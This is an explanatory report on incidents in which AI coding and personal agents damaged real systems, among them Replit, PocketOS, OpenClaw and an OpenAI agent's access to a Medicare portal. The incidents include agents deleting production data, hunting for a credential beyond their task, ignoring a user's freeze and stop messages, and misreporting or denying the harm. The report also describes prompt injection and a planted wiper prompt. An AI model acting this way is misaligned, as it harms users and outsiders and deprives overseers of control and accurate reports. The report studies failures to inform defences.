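# Documented failures of deployed AI agents and what they show

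## How AI agents act on real systems and how their failures become known

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to use, acts through them and continues from the results. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent runs commands, edits files, sends email and moves money. In July 2025 an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and since then users, companies and security researchers have reported many more failures, from lost photographs to payments of the wrong amount. People cite these reports as proof that agents are not ready for real systems, or that somebody set the agents up carelessly. Judging either claim requires knowing roughly how an agent works and where reports about agents come from.

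### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a programmer tells an agent that a web application's search page returns nothing and asks for a fix. The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that runs its commands, sets its permissions and asks the user for approval. The harness combines the request with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools, and sends everything to the model as text. The model replies with text that includes a command, perhaps one to find the word "search" in the project's files. The harness runs the command on the machine and adds the output to the text so far. From that longer text, the model produces a command to open one of the files, and then an edit to that file. The harness carries these out too, because the model has no direct access to the disk.

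After making the edit, the agent runs the project's tests, as a careful programmer would. Many test suites start by wiping the database tables they use and refilling them. This is harmless if the configuration file names a temporary database. If it names the production database, which holds the live data customers use, running the tests destroys customer records. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case built on this pattern, in which the project's documentation states that test and production share one database. In this test case, nobody attacks the agent or asks it to delete anything.

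*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. In the search page case, the agent may never have opened the file that names the database (observation), or it may have read the file without connecting it to the tests (understanding). It may have picked the riskier of two ways to run the tests (decision-making), or carried out a sound plan on the wrong path (execution). These labels describe behavior and don't imply a human-like mind. The harness can also be at fault. If it passes on only part of the terminal output, the model may not see the error messages.

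### Where damage can be stopped or undone

The deletion in that example needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. An agent that runs in a programmer's terminal can often use any credentials it finds there, including ones the programmer forgot about. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to a 1975 article on computer security by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, and they recommend keeping production credentials in an account that the agent cannot use. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent without such limits, which had remote login access to its user's computer, made unintended changes to the system and left the machine unusable.

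Keeping separate copies of the data also limits the damage an agent can do. If the tests run against a staging database with its own password, a wrong command ruins data that the team can rebuild. A sandbox, which confines what a program can read, change or reach, goes further and can cut the agent off from the network and most of the disk. But useful work tends to need the network, for instance to install packages, so people make exceptions to the sandbox's restrictions, and each exception needs its own limits.

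With approval prompts, the harness pauses for a person's approval before running certain commands. The protection depends on how carefully the person reviews each request. Requiring approval can also keep agents from finishing tasks. Wang and colleagues simulated a user who approved only the actions that the task called for. None of the five models they tested caused harm, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 with no defense in place.

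What the user has approved also matters, because agents can load tools from outside publishers, who can change a tool after the user accepts it. In a reconstruction of such a case, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the harness checked a fingerprint of the tool's description at every call.

After an agent runs a damaging command, a team may be able to restore what was lost, such as a deleted table, by returning the system to an earlier saved state. The team can rely on this process, called rollback, only if a backup exists, someone has tested that it restores, and the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete the backup along with the original. Rollback can't undo some kinds of damage, such as the release of customer data in an email.

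All of these barriers differ in kind from a written instruction. A developer can put "never change the production database" in the system prompt, and a user can repeat it in capitals. The instruction becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next command, which makes the forbidden command less likely but doesn't block it. A permission enforced by the system works whatever the model produces, because the database server rejects a deletion if the agent lacks the required credential. The Replit agent had production credentials, so it was able to break its standing rule against changes.

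How much a rule helps seems to depend heavily on the model and the situation. Wang and colleagues selected cases in which a model had caused harm in at least two of three runs, then repeated the rule in the user's message. Harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions, depending on the model. Defenses made of instructions or labels did better across a broader set of cases. GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 39 sessions, but Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 39.

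Enforced checks also have gaps, mostly where they look at the form of an action rather than its effect. A filter that blocks one file path doesn't protect the same data at another path. When Wang and colleagues rewrote their test cases to get around such checks, harm occurred again in 10% to 43% of sessions. That is a reason to prefer withholding a credential to filtering what an agent does with it.

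Unlike the failures described so far, prompt injection is a deliberate attack. The attacker places instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's description, so that the agent follows them. This is possible because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's words in the same stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell which it should follow.

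### How a failure becomes public

An outsider usually learns that records have vanished and little else. Ezell and colleagues argue that to find out why, an investigator needs the activity logs (every prompt, tool output and action), system documentation that includes the exact model version, and details of the agent's tools and how it got access to them. The companies that build and run agents hold most of this information and have little incentive to share it. They may also not keep the logs for long. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

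Public accounts of a failure often begin with a victim's post. The victim is well placed to establish the loss, and sometimes has screenshots of the session. The cause is harder for the victim to establish, because they may not know what permissions the agent had. Such posts also tend to quote the agent's explanation, which is weak evidence. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of the 136 sessions in which it had caused some.

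A vendor's statement can be much better evidence, since the vendor can read the logs. If a vendor confirms that its agent deleted the data, that settles the point for most purposes, because the admission is against the vendor's own interest. A vendor's claim that the customer misconfigured the product may well be true, but it deserves more suspicion because the vendor gains most from it. The most useful document is a full postmortem, in which the company involved reconstructs the events in order and names the step that failed.

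Security advisories establish that a named product had a flaw, generally one that the vendor has since fixed. The flaw need not have harmed anyone. In 2025, for example, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed this flaw, known as EchoLeak, after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories left out what an investigator would need to tell how and why the agent complied.

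Lists of "AI agent incidents" often mix demonstrations that damage was possible, such as EchoLeak, with harm that someone actually suffered, such as the Replit deletion. This is misleading because the two have different causes. Among 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues judged suitable for study, 72 caused harm in the wild and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products (the rest came from vendors' own evaluations and from threat reports). Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 real harms, so counting demonstrations as harm would greatly overstate its share of the harm so far. The low count of real harms doesn't show that prompt injection is a minor danger, since a demonstration may lead to a fix before any criminal uses the method, and victims of a quiet data theft may never find out.

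Most people learn about these failures through the press, and a press story is only as reliable as the reporter's sources. Incident databases then collect cases that have already been reported, which makes them easy to find and compare. The best known, the AI Incident Database, draws on news articles, so their errors carry over. Databases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody reports the sessions that went well.

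Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source available for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. They could not confirm seven. Only two, including one about a Swedish television show, conflicted outright with their sources, so entirely invented incidents seem rare, at least among stories prominent enough to be collected.

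### The Swedish television season

The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the whole finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on the channel TV4 on November 22, 2026. The production company, Mastiff, had reportedly given the agent access to the server that held the material. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarized the story for the Swedish news service Omni on October 14. Its headline presented the agent's deletion as fact, but in the article TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know of the AI claim.

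TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then gave Aftonbladet a fuller answer, which Landymore (2026) quoted in translation in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. She said the cause was the "human factor" and not an "AI agent that acted independently", and that the big problem was a backup that did not work. Landymore observed that this did not rule out AI involvement, which was a fair reading at the time because a person using an AI tool badly would fit Lindqvist's words. Five days later, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation had found human error, with no AI involved.

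News outlets differed in how quickly and clearly they reported the correction. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) had treated the claim as disputed from the first day, and the trade press put the denial in its headlines, as in C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay*. Entertainment sites were slower to correct the story. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, put TV4's explanation under the headline but said in the body that an AI agent had wiped out the season. A day later, Utley (2026), in *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*, still led with the agent. Accounts of the loss also differed. Örn reported many hundreds of days' work, Landymore a year's worth, and Prada weeks of editing.

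TV4's account is uncertain because the broadcaster is not a neutral party, the server belonged to Mastiff, and Priestley's article gives the finding without the logs behind it. Still, the account is supported by a named executive and an investigation, while the competing claim comes from anonymous sources. TV4 also seems unlikely to have invented a story as unflattering as its supplier deleting the show and the backup failing. The case should not count as an agent failure unless better evidence appears. A working backup would have made the deletion a minor nuisance, whoever or whatever caused it. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the season again, and the premiere moved to 2027.

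### The question in dispute

The Swedish case drops out of the record, but many others remain, and people who agree on all the facts of those cases still draw opposite lessons from them. Someone who focuses on the rule the Replit agent broke may conclude that such a program should not have access to live data, while someone who focuses on its credentials may conclude that any program, or any tired employee, would eventually have done the same damage with them.

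Such failures could mean that agents should not yet have access to real systems, or that people set up the access badly. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, settles this question only for tasks that don't need the dangerous permission. For example, a coding agent can repair a search page using a copy of the data. But an agent that deploys software, pays invoices or clears out a mailbox needs the permission that makes the harm possible, so the model's error rate matters even when the access is set up well.

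## Three incidents of July 2025: Replit, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q

Three failures involving AI coding agents became public between July 18 and July 23, 2025, and people have cited them together since. The evidence for them is uneven. Replit's chief executive confirmed that an agent deleted a customer's live data. The evidence that Google's Gemini CLI lost files comes from one user's report and the agent's own messages, and the usual explanation of the loss is probably wrong. An attacker got destructive instructions into a released Amazon product, but the company found that they never ran.

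### Replit

Jason Lemkin invests in software companies and runs SaaStr, a community for their founders. In July 2025 he tried "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI in ordinary language. He used Replit's platform, which supplied the agent, the hosting and the database. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the agent ran on Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin wanted to build a matchmaking service for founders and executives, based on SaaStr's contacts.

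The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) follows Jason Lemkin's posts about Replit day by day. He loved the service at first, and reported that he didn't mind spending $607.70 beyond his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days. He then complained that the agent kept hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and that it had misreported a unit test, an automatic check on one piece of code.

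Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze", telling the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. This was only an instruction, although Fortune made it sound like a lock by describing it as a protective measure intended to prevent changes to production systems. SaaStr, the customer, wrote in its own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. The platform also used a single database for development and live data, so a command that the agent ran while building the app could reach the live records. SaaStr partly accepted blame for this, saying it had never imagined that the development and live databases would be the same.

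On July 18 Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database. When he asked the agent about this, it confirmed the deletion and said the lost records covered 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. SaaStr later gave the same figures.

Most retellings also rely on the agent's messages for their explanation, which is that database queries came back empty and the agent "panicked" and ran commands without permission. This may be roughly what happened, but the evidence is thin. Lemkin posted screenshots but, as The Stack noted, not his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. The agent's messages were also unreliable on simpler points. In one, it said it had destroyed "months of work", though Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. In another, it rated the damage at 95 out of 100, but the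 data was recovered the next day. Researchers have since replayed the deletion under controlled conditions, which is a better way to look for a cause.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. On July 19 he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had promised this in its quick-start documentation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, attributed the error to the agent's lack of access to the proper internal documentation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. That would be enough to produce a confident wrong answer, so SaaStr's charge that the agent "attempted to conceal" the deletion goes further than the evidence. The false statement was still dangerous, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed.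 Fortune credits Lemkin with restoring the records, while Fast Company, as quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

The fabricated data seems to be a separate problem that later accounts merged with the deletion. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes the agent inventing reports and user data to hide what it had done. In The Register's chronology, Lemkin complained about fake data before the database disappeared, and a set of 4,000 fictional people was among the other errors he described in a video. It is also unclear what his eleven warnings in capital letters referred to. The Register quotes them right after mentioning the fictional people, while SaaStr links them to the freeze.

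Masad wrote on X on July 20 that a Replit agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and called this unacceptable. The post matters more as an admission than as the apology headlines took it to be. Masad said that Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically and was working on staging environments. He also promised better backups and rollback, documentation access for the agent, and a planning mode that would let users talk to the agent without risking their code.

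The separation is the important change because it puts live records out of the agent's reach. The planning mode does less because, as SaaStr observed, it doesn't enforce a freeze. On the day of Masad's post, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze in their first exchange of the morning. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that running a unit test wouldn't delete a database.

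The Stack doubted that "production" was the right word for what it considered a pet project, although Replit's own chief executive used it. The Stack has a fair point about the scale of the harm, which was small once the data came back.

Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin would not trust Replit with any further projects, but he had started using it again by July 19. He told Fortune that the changes were "good, important steps" but that vibe-coded apps were not yet ready for many commercial uses. He also said that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's claim about the data. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* he described five apps in live use, including a main site that was built entirely on Replit and had 15,000 to 20,000 users a month. He called the original matchmaking project a spectacular failure and said it was too complicated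 to debug. He advised testing everything the agent claims to have finished, expecting to roll back at least once a day during active development, and collecting as little personal data as possible.

By the time of SaaStr's *Vibe Coding*, Lemkin said he had built more than 12 apps and called himself a "mass convert". In 2026 he appeared with Masad at SaaStr's conference, where they discussed the agents SaaStr had built with Replit. He was hardly a neutral reviewer by then. Still, the best-known victim of an agent's deletion kept using agents, while warning that they would fabricate results and that security was the biggest risk for a commercial app.

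### Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI is Google's open-source coding agent for the command line. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, tried it in July 2025. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025) quotes him describing himself as a "curious PM" (product manager) rather than a developer. He asked Gemini CLI to rename a test folder left over from his experiments with Claude Code, Anthropic's rival agent, and to move the files in it to another folder, "anuraag_xyz project".

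Programmers went through Gupta's account in a thread on the forum Hacker News, which the site frontpage reproduces. The agent could not rename the folder it was working in, so it issued a command to create a new folder one level up. It then ran a command to move every file there, without listing the parent folder to check that the new one existed. That command left the subfolders behind, so the agent moved them separately. Afterwards, it could not find the files, and the original folder was empty.

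In its closing message, the agent declared the data lost and blamed the command to create the folder, which it said had "likely failed silently". This explanation was a guess based on the agent's own session. The agent added that security limits prevented it from searching outside the project folder.

Gupta attributed the loss to the files overwriting one another. Suppose a folder holds budget.txt, notes.txt and plan.txt, and a user wants to move them to a folder called "archive" that doesn't exist. Because there is no such folder, the command to move budget.txt to "archive" renames the file "archive" instead. Moving notes.txt to "archive" then replaces that file, and moving plan.txt replaces it again. Only the contents of plan.txt remain, in a file called "archive".

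This can happen, depending on the shell (the program that interprets the commands) and on whether the files move one at a time. The Hacker News readers tested or described the Linux and Windows Command Prompt behavior below. The move command in PowerShell, a newer Windows shell, does not replace existing files unless the user forces it to.

| Shell | One command moves all three files to a missing folder | Three commands move them one at a time |
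|---|---|---|
| Linux | Refuses, and all three files survive | Each file silently replaces the one before |
| Windows Command Prompt | Aborts, according to one reader; creates the folder, according to another | Asks before replacing a file, except when a batch file (a saved list of commands) runs the move |
| PowerShell | The first file takes the new name, and the others stay put with an error | The same |

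The agent moved all the files with a single command, and none of the three shells handles such a command as Gupta supposed. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes the session record as a PowerShell conversation. That doesn't quite settle which shell handled the move, since a harness can pass commands to a different shell from the one the user started it in. But overwriting should also have left one file with the new folder's name, and a reader who looked for it in the output of the agent's commands found none. Gupta had cautioned that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

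The database's summary, in which the moves allegedly "overwrote all but one file", is therefore questionable. The public account supports the narrower claim that the files left the folder, the agent could not find them again, and it had carried on without checking that the destination existed. A single directory listing before the move would have exposed the problem, whatever happened to the files afterwards. The database lists one press article for the incident and links to Gupta's report, so there is no vendor's finding to compare with his account, as there was with Replit.

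Readers also argued over whether Gupta should have protected himself. One asked why he had not used Gemini CLI's sandbox option, and another replied that it would not have helped, because the files were inside the folder the agent was allowed to change. The reply seems right for the move command, and a copy of the folder would have been the better precaution. Gupta concluded that he was ready to pay for Claude instead. Several readers answered that Claude Code had deleted their files too, including one who had asked it to remove a single function and lost the whole file. These anecdotes can't show which agent is safer, but they make switching vendors look like a weak remedy.

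### Amazon Q

The third incident involved no request to an agent. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and developers can install it as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension's source code is in a public GitHub repository, where outsiders can propose changes but should not be able to add them.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the breach to the system that built the extension. That system's configuration contained an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token, a credential with broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

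The attacker gave an account to the news site 404 Media, which SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) summarizes. The attacker said they proposed a change on July 13, received "admin credentials on a silver platter", and saw the planted code go out in the official release on July 17. AWS's bulletin gives no dates for these steps.

The planted prompt told Amazon Q to return the system to a "near-factory state" and to keep running until it had finished. Amazon Q was to delete the user's files and then use AWS's command-line tool on cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* lists the cloud targets as stored data, running servers and user accounts.

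AWS said that security researchers had alerted it to a possible unapproved change, and that its own forensic analysis then found the malicious commit. It revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. The public heard about the incident from 404 Media on the morning of July 23, six days after the release by the attacker's dating. AWS published its bulletin that evening and revised it on July 25. (AWSInsider dates the bulletin to July 19, but AWS's own page has July 23.)

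A spokesperson described updating to 1.85.0 as an "added precaution". The revised bulletin was firmer and told customers to stop using every copy of 1.84.0, because it still contained the malicious code, even though the code could not run. SC Media reported more than 964,000 installations of the extension, but that number covers its whole time on the marketplace, not just downloads of 1.84.0.

AWS inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had kept it from running, so the code changed nothing in any customer's environment. The attacker told 404 Media that the wiper was "defective" by design and was meant as a warning, to see whether AWS would admit to poor security. Both accounts could be true, since a deliberate syntax error is an easy way to disable a program, but the attacker also had an obvious reason to claim harmless intentions. AWS's inspection is good evidence of what the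 code could do, but it doesn't establish the attacker's intent.

Most of this was an ordinary software supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with a product before it reaches its users. An attacker could have used the same token and automatic release to deliver a conventional virus. The remedies for that part are well established and not specific to language models. They include tokens with narrower permissions and a review of every change before release.

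The payload depended on an agent. A conventional wiper contains its own deletion commands, but this attacker wrote instructions in English and left Amazon Q to find the files and cloud resources and work out many of the commands, using whatever access the developer had. This could do more damage than a fixed script, whose author has to anticipate what is on each machine, and a scanner looking for known malicious code might well miss a paragraph of English. But the model might have refused, or the harness might have paused for approval. Because the code never ran, the incident is no evidence of how the agent would have behaved, and it counts as a near miss rather than realized harm.

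Attackers could also exploit Amazon Q without tampering with it. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin of October 7, that prompt injection could lead Amazon Q to run commands such as "find" and "ping" without the user's confirmation. The company had fixed this with two updates in July.

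## Later incidents and the dispute over blame

After the July 2025 deletion, Replit began separating development data from live data. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses, already had a separate staging environment in April 2026. But a coding agent working in that environment found a credential that also worked on the live one, and used it to delete the company's live database.

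### PocketOS

The main source is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, an account that the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosts PocketOS. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation. In nine seconds, a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands, deleted the production volume and the backups stored on it.

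Many reports date the deletion to April 25, the day Crane posted. According to his account, it happened on a Friday afternoon, one day after Railway's April 23 announcement, so the date was April 24.

The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning customers came to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

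Crane blamed Cursor and Railway more than the model. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands harmful to production systems, but the two safeguards he found were written instructions in Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. He called system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". He also noted that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. He answered the objection that he should have used a better model by saying that he was paying for the flagship.

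Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. Like the Replit agent's explanations, this is weak evidence about the cause. The rule it quoted about destructive commands also concerned git, a program that tracks versions of code, not cloud storage. The agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging is plausible, because the command Crane published identifies the volume by an ID that doesn't show which environment it belongs to, though the agent could have looked this up first.

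Crane complained that Railway's API deleted a production volume without any confirmation, that Railway's tokens allowed any operation, and that Railway kept backups on the volume they were supposed to protect. Mahmoud Abdelwahab conceded much of this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

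Crane wrote that Railway had no way to narrow a token's access. According to Abdelwahab, customers could limit a token to one workspace or one project, but Crane's had access to the whole account, and Railway's setup page didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing PocketOS's production domains might still have been able to delete its production data.

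Railway knew about the gap. Another customer had lost a volume through the same API call on April 13, and a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned. Two weeks later, Railway recovered PocketOS's data after the same kind of deletion, so "permanent" seems to have reflected Railway's policy more than a technical limit.

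Crane announced the recovery on April 27. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that it appeared complete and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic seemed to have commented. Abdelwahab said that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. So the common summary that the agent destroyed the database and every backup is wrong, although nobody at PocketOS could have known that over the weekend.

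Some people also criticized Crane. One user in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* wrote that customers should be fine if they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a nonprofit that supports journalists, partly blamed the loss on a decision to give the agent access to production. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, likewise wrote that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. If Crane's account is right, nobody made that decision, because the agent was working in staging and found the token itself. The forum user's complaint is fairer, since Crane left a powerful token where an agent could read it. He also relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted along with the volume.

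### Other causes

DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs free data courses, lost its course platform in early 2026 because of an outdated file. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began building duplicates. He asked the agent to clean these up. By then the agent was using an old copy of the state file that listed the live platform, and when it ran a command to destroy everything listed, it deleted the real database. AWS restored the data about a day later. Terraform worked as designed, and a person who trusted the same file could have run the same command.

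In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, which had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the conversation outgrew the amount of text the model could take in at once, so the harness replaced the older part with a summary that left out her instruction. The agent started deleting emails, continued despite the messages she sent from her phone, and stopped only when she got to the computer it was running on.

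In July 2026 users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was deleting their data. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes two of them: the investor Matt Shumer, who lost almost every file on a Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos, who lost a production database. Willison (2026) reproduces an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. In most of the cases OpenAI investigated, users had switched on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or its automatic review of risky actions. The model tried to point $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder itself.

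This can happen if the change lasts for only one command. A later command to delete "$HOME" then uses the original value and removes all the user's files. The explanation fits Shumer's loss well but Lemos's less well, because a production database isn't normally stored in a developer's home folder. The mistake wasn't unique to OpenAI. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac by running a command, quoted by Willison (2025), that included the home folder in a list of project folders to remove.

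The Australian case is different because the agent was not a released product. On September 23, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that in June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access occurred during internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards typical of public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency.

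Some researchers doubted at first that this was a hack. Alexander Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the site's archived code sent visitors to a page that needed no login. OpenAI's own notification, which ABC News later obtained, weakens that objection. The company wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions and had created a small test file there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

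OpenAI's security team had documented the access by August 12, but the company did not notify the government until September 10, when it emailed a public address for security tips. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry on October 6. Kwon said the company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025.

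OpenAI found the Australian breaches during a review that followed its agents' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. Those agents were also under evaluation, not deployed.

Both episodes give some evidence of what models will do to finish a dull research task when the usual safeguards are missing, but not of how often products fail in customers' hands. In both cases, outsiders bore the consequences of a company's test.

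### Amazon's Kiro and the word "user"

The dispute over blame is clearest in a much smaller outage. In the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Employees also described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer.

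Amazon published a correction that attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service, which customers use to analyze their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer inquired about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

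These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. An agent chose a destructive action and an overly broad access role allowed it. The service would have stayed up if either had been absent. Gizmodo granted that a person could have made the same error but replied that an agent had made this one.

Amazon's version also leaves open who the "user" was. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reported that the tools had operator-level permissions and that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents. If so, the company that set the rules was at least as much at fault as the engineer. The article also quoted a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon sells Kiro and had set a target for its staff's use of AI tools, so it had reasons to prefer an explanation that cleared the agent. The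 employees were anonymous, and some disliked the tools.

In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail site had suffered four serious incidents in one week, and that internal documents linked them to the company's AI tools.

### Where people put the blame

After losing a database to GPT-5.6 Sol, Lemos concluded, "It is not safe." The model's system card provides some support for this beyond individual losses. OpenAI wrote there that in simulated deployments, the model took "severity level 3" actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as some deletions of data. Newer models are evidently not always safer in this respect. Vanlightly, a software engineer writing after the Replit and Gemini CLI incidents, wrote that those agents had also failed to repair the damage they did.

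Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as they hand over more control, and that nobody should build agents that operate without human constraints. TechRadar gave a cruder rule in its headline for *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*: "Do not let programs run commands on your machine", which, taken literally, would rule out most software installers.

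People who build tools for agents tend to reply that anything with access to a database will sometimes make a mistake, so the database should be able to survive one. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) says that these "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, and backups stored away from the data. Almost any of these remedies would have spared PocketOS the weekend's disruption, whatever model it used, which is a strong argument for starting with them.

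However, Madden's employer sells database tools, and Railway's post also promoted Railway's products for agents. Abdelwahab says one of these products makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" because it has a fixed set of tools. That is an overstatement, since an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use.

Withholding a dangerous permission also doesn't work when the task requires it. In August 2026 Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), commented on an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant booked further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. Denying it access to the booking system would have meant not using the assistant at all. The gym's software was presumably also at fault if one customer's assistant could remove another customer. But most people who found that flaw would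 have understood that the request didn't include taking a stranger off the list.

Commenters often blame careless users. When Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,000 files in September 2026, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, summed up the mood on Reddit as "a classic case of FAFO", slang for getting what you asked for. A Tom's Hardware reader complained that new coders set their agents to confirm everything automatically. Users are sometimes to blame. The Codex users who turned off the sandbox, for example, had accepted a known risk.

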